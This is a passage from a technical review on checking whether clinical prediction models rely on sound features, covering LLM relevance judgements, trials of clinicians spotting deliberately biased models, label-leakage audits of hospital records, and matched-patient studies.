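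In *A Methodology to Extract Knowledge from Datasets Using ML*, Sánchez-de-Madariaga, Pascual Carrasco and Muñoz Carrero (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 to decide which pairs of features were medically relevant in four public datasets on liver, heart and kidney disease. They asked, for example, whether diabetes and anaemia act together to cause heart failure. They accepted an answer only if both models gave it. A medical professional then reviewed the lists and confirmed about 85% to 90% of the entries.

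That figure probably overstates how good the lists are. The reviewer saw the answers before judging them, and someone can propose a plausible connection between almost any two features in a heart dataset. Sánchez-de-Madariaga and colleagues struggled to get any "not relevant" answers, so they counted hesitant replies as negative. Even so, their heart-failure list links anaemia to 10 of the 11 other features, and nearly every model would match a list like that.

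Other researchers compared language models' rankings with those of models trained on patient data. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of deaths after brain haemorrhage, found a Spearman correlation of 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the prompt, between language-model and SHAP rankings of 18 features. Only the highest value was statistically significant (P = 0.049), which is weak evidence given that four prompts were tested. Kabir and Munira (2026), in *LLM4CKD*, studied early kidney disease and inferred the language models' priorities from a second model instead of asking for them. The language models' predictions depended heavily on the prompt. With the same features, Mistral-7B had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 with one prompt format and 0.50 with another, so priorities inferred from its predictions could also change with the wording. All five language models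 in the study were small, so stronger ones may behave differently.

A language model's ranking can be right even if it correlates poorly with a trained model's ranking. If the trained model used the oxygen ratio to detect breathing tubes, its ranking should differ from one based on sound medical expectations. Agreement among language models' rankings is not strong evidence that they are right, because the models were trained on much the same text.

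Comparisons with doctors are a better test, and the results are more favourable. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) had seven language models rank preventive services while playing the parts of 137 physicians. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the real physicians' rankings, and models built for step-by-step reasoning did better than the others (0.90 against 0.79). In the study of cardiovascular risk, five of eleven language models equalled or beat the clinicians' combined kappa of 0.52, but some of the eleven confused the lowest risk class with the highest, which no clinician did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies in which language models graded medical text or decisions. It found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks and models.

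Ranking preventive services and applying a risk guideline both draw on published advice, which language models have been trained on. The task that matters here, judging whether a stable 80-year-old with an oxygen ratio of 333 is at high risk, requires something closer to bedside experience. Single judgements also look less reliable than averages. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, a language model agreed with the clinicians' overall preferences, but its kappa with individual clinicians was between −0.03 and 0.08.

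A language model may also have been trained on papers about the dataset under examination. Thousands of publications use MIMIC, and some presumably report importance rankings distorted by the miscoded coma scores. A language model could repeat those rankings as medical knowledge, and the comparison would then seem to confirm the error that 15 doctors caught. The doctors' ratings of the 126 rules are public, so researchers could test whether a language model flags the same faults. They would also need rules from a newer, unpublished dataset, because the language model's training data may include the published ratings.

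## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a misdirected model

The doctors who caught the miscoded coma scores had rated each group of patients before learning its death rate. At work, though, clinicians see a model's prediction and the reasons for it together, often in a hurry. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that clinicians who see a bad reason will discount the prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with deliberately faulty models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

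### A trial with deliberately biased models

The trial was an online survey run from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 US states. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. They read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause. The first two vignettes had no model predictions and served as the baseline. The next six included predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones, and the last included a hypothetical colleague's opinion.

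One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another gave a high probability of heart failure to anyone with a body-mass index of 30 or more. According to a copy of the trial registration, BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, participants still saw standard predictions for the other two diseases, so only one of the three scores was faulty.

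The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions of an image that most affect the model's output. They appeared whenever the score was above 50. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

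Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore found no significant benefit from heatmaps, though it can't rule out one large enough to undo more than half of the harm from the biased models. Heatmaps also added about 1.5 points with the standard models. If clinicians had been using heatmaps to tell good models from bad, the gain with the biased models should have been much larger than that.

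Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted the biased models' false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had little reason to be suspicious. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy rather than whether clinicians noticed a problem with the model, so some may have found a heatmap odd and followed the score anyway.

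### Heatmaps and named features

To find the age bias from a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, guess that bone density matters there, and remember that bone density falls with age. A ranked list would name age directly. Feature names can expose a bad reason more plainly than a heatmap can. For example, *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care, built on MIMIC-III, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death.

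According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), heatmaps show where a model's evidence lies but not what it is. In its large experiment with human readers, however, heatmaps gave meaningful help in two of three tasks, one of which was detecting bias. They failed where the important regions of different classes looked alike, as may often be the case in medical scans. In one experiment reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

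A list of named features can also hide a model's faults. Few doctors would object to age ranking near the top in a pneumonia model, since pneumonia is more common in old people. But the model used by Jabbour and colleagues based its answer on age alone, and a ranking that doesn't show how much each feature contributes would not reveal this. A list should therefore be better than a heatmap at exposing reliance on priests' visits and ward codes, but perhaps no better for features that have some medical basis.

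The two displays also tend to serve different tasks. A clinician sees a heatmap with one patient's prediction and has to decide about that patient. A committee can study a ranking for the whole model before anyone uses the model, solely to find faults. The trial's result applies most directly to SHAP charts shown at the bedside, and much less to a committee's review.

### Experiments with SHAP charts

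In the closest test of whether clinicians can pick out a faulty model from SHAP charts, they did no better than guessing. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted whether men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. They first asked five clinicians which features should always lower the chance of survival as they increase, and arrived at nine, including age, tumour stage and prostate-specific antigen level. They then trained pairs of models in which one had to respect these directions and the other could violate them.

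Six clinicians with expertise in prostate cancer compared the two models on 216 patients, 36 each. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one for each model, showing the five largest SHAP values, and picked the chart they thought showed the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%); guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

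Inexperience with the charts is unlikely to explain the result, because the clinicians had watched a training video and answered test questions about SHAP. The comparison was also easier than a random one, since the team had chosen the pairs of models, and half of the patients, for large differences in SHAP values. Vallon and colleagues emphasise that the odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about 34% for each unit of difference between the two sets of SHAP values (P = 0.031), and conclude that clinicians find the better model more easily when the models differ more. That may be so, but the overall rate was no better than chance, even in a sample chosen partly for large differences.

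The display partly explains why clinicians missed the fault in the unconstrained models. Predicted survival in these models went up and down as, for example, tumour stage increased. A chart for one patient shows only one point on that curve, so the fault is mostly invisible, but it is easy to see in a plot of predicted survival against stage.

Another experiment kept the model unchanged but corrupted its explanations. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the features behind each recommendation. Across 40 cases, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the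 features and had experts confirm that the results made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations then shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians.

The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a lower score doesn't prove that the clinicians were fooled. A clinician who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and became less confident could also have scored lower, as could one who rejected the recommended dose, which was as good as before. The experiment shows that the content of an explanation affects decisions, but it does not give a detection rate, and ten cases with eight readers were too few to estimate one precisely.

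The largest of these experiments took place outside medicine. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with a model's score and either no explanation or a bar chart from one of eight versions of SHAP. No version significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by 49% to 58%. The largest increase came from the conditional version, which can give credit to features the model does not use. The researchers planted no faults, so the results are evidence about overconfidence and only indirectly about whether reviewers detect faults.

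In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students took part in six debugging sessions in which they marked a model's visual concepts as spurious or not. Unlike the clinicians who saw the biased pneumonia model, the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts and needed only ordinary knowledge of pictures to judge them.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding a model's doubtful predictions undid part of the harm that inaccurate predictions did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without any model, apparently because they took a missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong.

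### Inventing a reason afterwards

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may invent a reason for whatever ranks high, as may have happened with the ECG measurements described earlier. Enlarged prostate in a diabetes model might suggest hormones, inflammation or obesity, and a reviewer who has found such an explanation stops checking whether the feature is a proxy. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that displays such as attention heatmaps often serve as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. A reviewer's approval is a weak test of the model if no ranking could have counted against it.

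Writing expectations down before seeing the rankings helps if those expectations could turn out to be wrong. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) used 15 features to study 233 patients. They stated in advance that the five features with the highest SHAP values would include at least one behavioural feature, such as meal frequency or snacking. Only those two features described eating habits, but a random top five would include at least one of them 57% of the time, so a correct prediction would have meant little.

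The leading features were weight regain, body-mass index before and after surgery, HbA1c and the use of oral diabetes drugs. None is an eating habit, yet the abstract concludes that remission is both clinical and behavioural. Weight regain can be classed as behaviour or not, and the written prediction should have removed that choice by naming the features that would count as behavioural.

Clinicians can also record their own judgment on each case before they see the model's explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a sepsis study in which physicians first ranked the key features themselves. This takes more of the physicians' time than asking whether they agree with the model, but it records what they expected without any prompting.

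Decoys, which are features that the model hardly uses, help measure how readily a panel approves of any feature. Suppose a panel receives the model's top ten features and ten decoys in random order, and has to pick the ten that a sound model should rely on. A panel that guessed would pick five of the top ten on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. The decoys need to resemble the top features in type and in how common they are, or the panel can succeed by picking whatever sounds familiar. If the panel instead judges each feature separately, accepting nine of the top ten is not evidence for the model if the panel also accepts nine of the decoys.

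High agreement in such a test shows that the model relies on the features clinicians expect, but not that they would notice a fault. To test that, researchers need to plant a fault in a model, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and then show clinicians rankings from the sound and faulty models without saying which is which. They should report how often clinicians reject each model's rankings, because a clinician who rejects everything will also catch every fault.

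### Panels that rate explanations

Most published studies of explanations do not test whether clinicians notice a misdirected model. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites a review of 213 studies in cardiology, of which 43% did not validate their explanations, 37% only compared them with the literature and 11% involved clinical experts. When experts do take part, they often only give a rating. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patients each and gave SHAP plots of the whole model 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. The clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) preferred charts of symptoms with a written summary to the usual SHAP bars. Such feedback is useful for designing a display, but clinicians can find an explanation clear even when it shows the model using a bad reason.

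In some studies, clinicians see only correct model outputs. The experts in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* judged five cases of normal or impaired cognition, all of which the model had classified correctly. They accepted both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of responses and wrongly rejected the prediction in another 15%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, and its authors acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair performance.

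Clinicians can rate an explanation highly even when it does not protect them from a model's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a survey of 97 clinicians in which Grad-CAM heatmaps scored well for understandability and trust. The same type of heatmap did not stop the biased models from misleading clinicians.

An experiment with 200 people suggests why ratings mislead. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a curve, and varied how much of the highlighting fell on the part that determined the decision. Participants predicted less accurately when 70% or 55% of the highlighting was correct than when all of it was. Their own ratings matched how well they predicted only when the highlighting was fully correct. This may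 matter for hospitals, which usually ask for ratings because they do not know whether the explanation is correct, although the participants were not clinicians and the curves had no meaning outside the task.

Editing the explanation can even produce a high rating. In the insulin study, He and colleagues found that ordinary SHAP rankings conflicted with medical knowledge, so they added medical constraints to the explanation method but left the dosing model unchanged. Three endocrinologists, who did not know which version they were reading, then judged 74% of the items fully correct, compared with 53% before. The blinding was sound, but only the explanations had improved. One constraint stopped them from emphasising missing records. If the dosing model did use missing records, as the intensive-care model used the missing oxygen ratios, the edited explanations would hide the fault from the clinicians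 meant to find it.

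## Audits that trace top features to paperwork, timing and treatment

An auditor can investigate a strange feature by checking when and why someone recorded it in the hospital database, without judging whether it sounds medically reasonable. Those circumstances often explain why a feature predicts an outcome, and checking them can reveal faults in plausible-looking features as well as odd ones.

### Diagnosis codes filed after discharge

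Hospitals describe each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during the stay, and they finalise them only after the patient has left or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI prediction models and Label Leakage*, describe an imagined patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies several days later after a cardiac arrest. Early in the stay, the record contains only the code for abdominal pain. A researcher who downloads the finished record also gets the codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest, so a model can predict the death using information that wasn't available early in the stay.

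They measured the effect in MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston database that contained the miscoded coma scores. The data covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. They trained three models to predict death in hospital from age, sex and the diagnosis codes of the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The models' AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.98. The journal version lists only the codes as features and reports almost the same figures. They tested the models on later admissions than those used for training, but this does not expose the fault, because coders had finished those records too.

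The table shows where some of the codes ranked in the journal version. A dash means that the code was outside the top 20.

| Diagnosis code | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Do not resuscitate | – | 2 | 1 |
| Cardiac arrest | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Acute respiratory failure | – | 4 | 2 |
| Brain death | 3 | – | – |
| Sinus infection | 8 | – | – |
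| Broken shoulder blade | – | – | 5 |
| Superficial injury of the cornea | – | – | 17 |

Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate codes usually record decisions that doctors and families made because they already expected the patient to die. Brain death is a form of death, so a code for it records the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

The ranking methods may explain some of the odder entries. The logistic regression ranking used odds ratios, which do not depend on how common a code is, so rare codes could reach the top. By default, the software for boosted trees averages a feature's benefit over the splits that use it instead of adding it up, so a rare code that helped in a single split can rank high. This may be why a broken shoulder blade ranked fifth.

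Ramadan and colleagues then checked how often researchers make this mistake. They reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as features, although the database's documentation warns against it. The count does not measure how much each study's accuracy depended on the codes, some of which describe long-standing conditions, such as diabetes, that the doctors knew about from the start. The review covered only MIMIC, so the rate could be different for hospitals' private datasets.

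### The haemorrhoid code

In the preprint, the random forest also gave importance to a code for external haemorrhoids without complications, which is not an established sign of approaching death or protection against it. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that the code reflects what clinicians were paying attention to, since clinicians record minor complaints when a patient is stable and have more urgent things to write down when a patient is dying.

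An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients die, and that haemorrhoids affect 10% of both survivors and those who die. Staff enter the haemorrhoid code for half the affected survivors but only one in twenty of the affected patients who die, so 490 survivors and one patient who died have the code. The death rate is 0.2% with the code and 2.1% without it, so haemorrhoids appear to cut the risk of death by about 90%.

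The explanation is reasonable, but the team did not test it. In the journal version, the haemorrhoid code is absent from the random forest's top 20, and the team explains the corneal injury code in the boosted-tree ranking the same way. That code could easily mean the opposite, because heavily sedated patients often can't close their eyes properly, which makes corneal injuries a known hazard of intensive care. Neither tree ranking shows whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk.

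Comparing death rates with and without each code would show whether the code is associated with higher or lower mortality. If the haemorrhoid explanation is right, other trivial codes should also be more common among survivors. The difference should shrink when an auditor compares patients who were equally ill on arrival, because the code would then provide less information about how ill they were.

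### Features that contain the answer

Treatments can leak a diagnosis even when they are in the record at the time of prediction. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, examined a published model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within a year with an AUROC of 0.87. The article about the model discussed age, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors, but five of the top six features in its appendix were common blood-pressure drugs. As in the hypertension model of Grout and colleagues, the drugs may have marked patients who were already being treated. According to UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage*, the developers reported that the model was in use in Maine.

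Deleting the drugs from the features would not fully solve this problem. The treated patients would still be counted as new cases, and a retrained model could recognise them in other ways, such as by their frequent visits. The AUROC of Grout and colleagues' model barely changed when they removed such drugs. It is safer to leave everyone who already takes the drugs out of both training and testing.

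Removing a feature made a much larger difference in another example from Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would be transferred to intensive care, using features that included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after the transfer. When they removed ventilation, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%.

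Features that leak future information can also look sensible. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its model, which uses data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death, included total length of stay as a feature. Length of stay is known only once the patient leaves or dies, though few clinicians would object to seeing it in a ranking. The researchers removed it and also excluded diagnosis codes, because the codes had no time stamps.

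In some datasets, the label is calculated from the features. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, audited two public autism screening datasets for which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. For toddlers, the label was positive whenever the score on a ten-item questionnaire exceeded 3, and many models had received the ten answers as features, so they only had to learn the scoring rule. A ranking of those answers would closely match textbook descriptions of autism, because the questionnaire's designers drew on the same knowledge.

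With only demographic features and family and medical history, the AUROC was 0.77. Even that may overstate the model's performance, because one of the features, age group, separates the toddlers, 69% of whom had a positive label, from older people whose labels came from a different questionnaire. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, reports that many studies had a similar problem because they predicted whether patients had the disease from laboratory values that help to define it.

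Written notes are harder to check than single fields. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that staff often mention plans to send a patient home in daily notes written before the formal discharge. Filtering by time stamp does not remove those notes, and deleting explicit discharge terms misses indirect hints, so the paper proposes inspecting what a model relies on both before and after final training.

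### Orders and bills as records of suspicion

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. The order itself is a record of the doctor's suspicion, separate from what the result shows about the patient. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) use the term "clinician-initiated data" for such orders, prescriptions, referrals and other non-routine decisions. They set out to measure how well a model could predict from these data without any test results.

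The researchers used billing records for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed what staff had done and charged for on the first calendar day, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. One sample bill includes an ECG, two troponin tests, aspirin and heparin, and most doctors could guess from it that the patient was having a heart attack. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with a published benchmark that used full medical records.

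| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the billing models' improvement over that was 78% to 89% of the benchmark's. They used about 120 features per patient, compared with the benchmark's 217,000, according to the team's blog post, *Behind the paper*. They also often had much less than a day of data because the first day ended at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges.

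Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that the predictions of models with similar accuracy may reflect what doctors already suspect. Their results show that this is possible, but not that the benchmark model worked that way. The two models covered different patients and hospitals. The billing models also received age, insurance type, and the source and urgency of the admission, and simpler models with only these features already captured most of the predictive information. Some charges also reflect the patient's condition quite directly. For example, a charge for a drug that raises blood pressure usually means that the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

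The distinction matters most when the doctor's suspicion is wrong. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the order still predicts a high risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, which creates a pattern of care that was not in the training data.

### The hour of a blood test

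Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing and the results of laboratory tests predicted whether patients would be alive three years later. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of test. For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having had the test was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had been tested usually had worse survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others common in routine check-ups, they had better survival.

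Both low and high white blood cell counts can be signs of illness, yet patients with normal counts measured at unusual times often did worse than patients with abnormal counts measured at ordinary times.

| Normal count | Alive after three years | Abnormal count | Alive after three years (low / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Test at 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Test on Sunday | 87.8% | Test on Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
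| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain that the patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick. Early-morning tests are also much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, which accounted for part of the association between the hour of a test and survival. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that wards routinely draw blood early so results are ready for morning rounds. A 4 a.m. test may therefore show only that the patient was an inpatient, not that a doctor was worried that night.

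Across all the test types, timing often predicted survival better than the result did. For 210 types, the team could study two consecutive tests per patient. Timing or results improved on predictions from age, sex and race for 174 of these, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 (68%). Timing was better for creatinine, glucose and potassium, while results were better for albumin, lactate and troponin. Timing's advantage came largely from the interval between the two tests. In models of a single test, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 types and the hour of the day for 104. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple, so the study does not show how much timing would add to a model with a full medical history.

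Timing can also create patterns that only look biological. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a 24-hour rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more intensive testing of sicker patients.

### Citizenship in a mental health dataset

Sometimes a top feature makes sense but looks wrong because the reader has misunderstood what the model predicts. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) trained three models on a survey of 1,242 people about mental health in the technology industry. They measured each answer's importance by counting the cases in which it belonged to a minimal set of answers that guaranteed a positive prediction regardless of the other answers.

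In the logistic regression, the feature that counted most often was US citizenship, in 158 of 553 positive cases (29%). In the neural network, it was medical coverage, in 186 cases. The paper also names citizenship as the leading feature of the third model, with 165 cases, but its table shows 173 for another feature.

The label recorded whether a person had sought treatment, not whether they were ill. Insurance, cost and local attitudes all affect who seeks treatment, and they differ between countries, so citizenship could predict the label without being a symptom. An auditor should still look up the survey question, since a field that analysts call citizenship may record where somebody lives. The ranking may fairly describe access to care, but a clinic that used the model to find people with mental illness would tend to miss those who had never been able to get help.

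The same paper's breast-cancer results appear to contain a labelling error. In two of its models, a small maximum radius of the cell nuclei is the leading reason for a positive diagnosis, although large nuclei are the sign of cancer. The paper counts 357 of the 569 tumours as positive, but the public dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. The analysis therefore seems to have counted the benign tumours as cancer, which would make its comparison with clinical reasoning meaningless for this dataset. An auditor should check how the label was made before investigating any feature.

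### Five questions for tracing a feature

1. Who records the field, and why? A nurse, a billing coder, a machine and a data analyst all produce fields that look alike in a spreadsheet. Ramadan and colleagues recommend asking both clinicians and the technical staff who know how the database was built.

2. When does the value become available? The developers should fix the moment of prediction first, then check when the record system stored each value. Other times in the record can mislead. Flags that mark a diagnosis as present on admission look like a solution, but coders add them after they have assigned the codes. The way developers cut the records matters as well. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes datasets in which the records of patients with sepsis stop when the sepsis begins, while those of other patients run until discharge. Time since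 admission then reveals the label, although it is always known at the bedside.

3. Does the value exist because somebody suspected the disease? An auditor can train one model on whether a test was ordered and another on its results. If the first is nearly as accurate, the test's high rank may say more about the doctors' suspicions than about the patients' blood.

4. How did the analysts fill in missing values? Gaps are rarely random. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those in a high-risk class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. Filling the gaps with an average can turn a test value into a sign that nobody ordered the test, as happened with the oxygen ratio in intensive care. Repeating the last measurement causes a different problem. Hendel (2026),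 in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested whether a program could tell that two intensive-care records came from the same patient. The AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.993 when the analysts carried the last measurement forward. A model can exploit this if the same patients appear in both the training and the test data, so developers should put all of a patient's records on one side of the split.

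5. Does the field differ between sites? Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues give the example of patient numbers, which should mean nothing but can reveal which patients came from a cancer hospital. Sample-type fields, which reached the top of a ranking in a study of macular degeneration, call for the same check. An auditor can compare how often each site fills in the field, and see whether it still predicts the disease among patients from a single site.

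### Unusable features and fragile ones

These audits divide suspect features into two groups that need different remedies. A feature is unusable if its value does not exist at the moment of prediction, or exists only because the outcome has already happened or a doctor already knows about it. Other features are available in time but fragile, because their predictive value depends on habits of care or record-keeping that can change.

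| Feature | Outcome | Status | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative-care code from the same stay | Death in hospital | Unusable | Use only codes from earlier stays |
| Total length of stay | Death, predicted at 48 hours | Unusable | Remove it |
| Blood-pressure drugs | New high blood pressure | Unusable | Exclude patients who already take them |
| Hour of a blood test | Death within three years | Fragile | Test the model at other hospitals and recheck it regularly |
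| Troponin order | Heart attack | Fragile | Add the result and check patients whose result was normal |

Whether a feature is usable depends on the prediction task. Mechanical ventilation is unusable for predicting a transfer to intensive care, but a model that predicts death among patients already on ventilators can use it. A time-stamped palliative-care order is available before death, unlike the billing code, but a warning based on it would tell doctors little that they had not already concluded. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue for this reason that a rule against using future information is not enough, and developers also have to consider how often a model makes predictions and where those predictions apply.

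Testing a model at another hospital can expose features that depend on local practice, because that hospital may draw blood at different hours or order troponin more freely. The test often misses features that are unusable because they are recorded only after the prediction is needed. If the second hospital also finalises its codes after discharge, a model that relies on a code for brain death will appear to perform very well there too.

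A silent trial is a better test for unusable features. The model runs on live records while clinicians treat patients without seeing its output, so it can use only what the record contains at that moment. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, found label leakage this way at Duke University, in a model for detecting sepsis in children. A silent trial at one hospital can still miss fragile features, because the habits they depend on are the same as in the training data. It also can't show how doctors will change what they order once they see the predictions.

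## Matched-patient studies and checks against genetic databases

An audit can explain why a billing code or scanner field ranks highly, but it reveals little about a condition such as a cataract that an eye doctor correctly recorded years before the predicted disease. Researchers can compare patients of the same age to test whether such a condition predicts the disease only because both become more common with age.

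### How matching works

In a matched study, the analyst matches each patient who has the disease with one or more people who don't but are similar in chosen respects, such as age, sex and contact with the hospital. In the earlier cataract example, matching on age group would make cataract equally common in both groups, so it would no longer help a model predict the disease.

Exact matching pairs people who agree on every chosen variable. Matches soon become hard to find, because ten age bands, two sexes and six yes-or-no symptoms already make 1,280 combinations. Propensity-score matching is less strict. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts from the matching variables who has the disease, then pairs people with similar predicted probabilities. Two people with the same score can still differ in age if another variable offsets the difference, so the analyst has to compare the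 groups afterwards. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Many researchers accept values below 0.1.

Analysts can match the training patients and refit the model to get a new ranking of the features that still separate otherwise similar people. They can also match only the test patients, without refitting the model, in which case the fall in AUROC measures how much of the model's accuracy depended on the matched variables.

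### Alzheimer's disease, seven years ahead

Tang, Rankin and colleagues (2024) refitted their models on matched patients in *Leveraging electronic health records and knowledge networks for Alzheimer’s disease prediction*. They used University of California, San Francisco records of 749 people whom memory clinic specialists had diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and 250,545 people with no dementia diagnosis. They trained random forests on the diagnoses, prescriptions and abnormal test results recorded by five points in time, from seven years to one day before a dementia diagnosis or a prescription for a dementia drug first appeared in the record.

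The matched models used eight controls for each patient, chosen by propensity score. The matching variables were age, birth year, sex, race and ethnicity, and measures of hospital contact, such as years on record and number of visits. The table gives the average AUROC on patients held back from training.

| Training patients | Features | Seven years before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | Clinical only | 0.72 | 0.81 |
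| Unmatched | Clinical, demographic and visits | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Matched | Clinical only | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Matched | Clinical, demographic and visits | 0.61 | 0.71 |

All four models were tested on the same unmatched patients, so the 0.58 is the score in the general patient population of a model that could not learn from age. It does not measure how well medical history separates people of the same age. Matching also cut the number of controls in training from about 175,000 to about 4,200, which could by itself lower accuracy and change the ranking. Training on 4,200 randomly chosen controls would have separated the effect of matching from the effect of having fewer controls.

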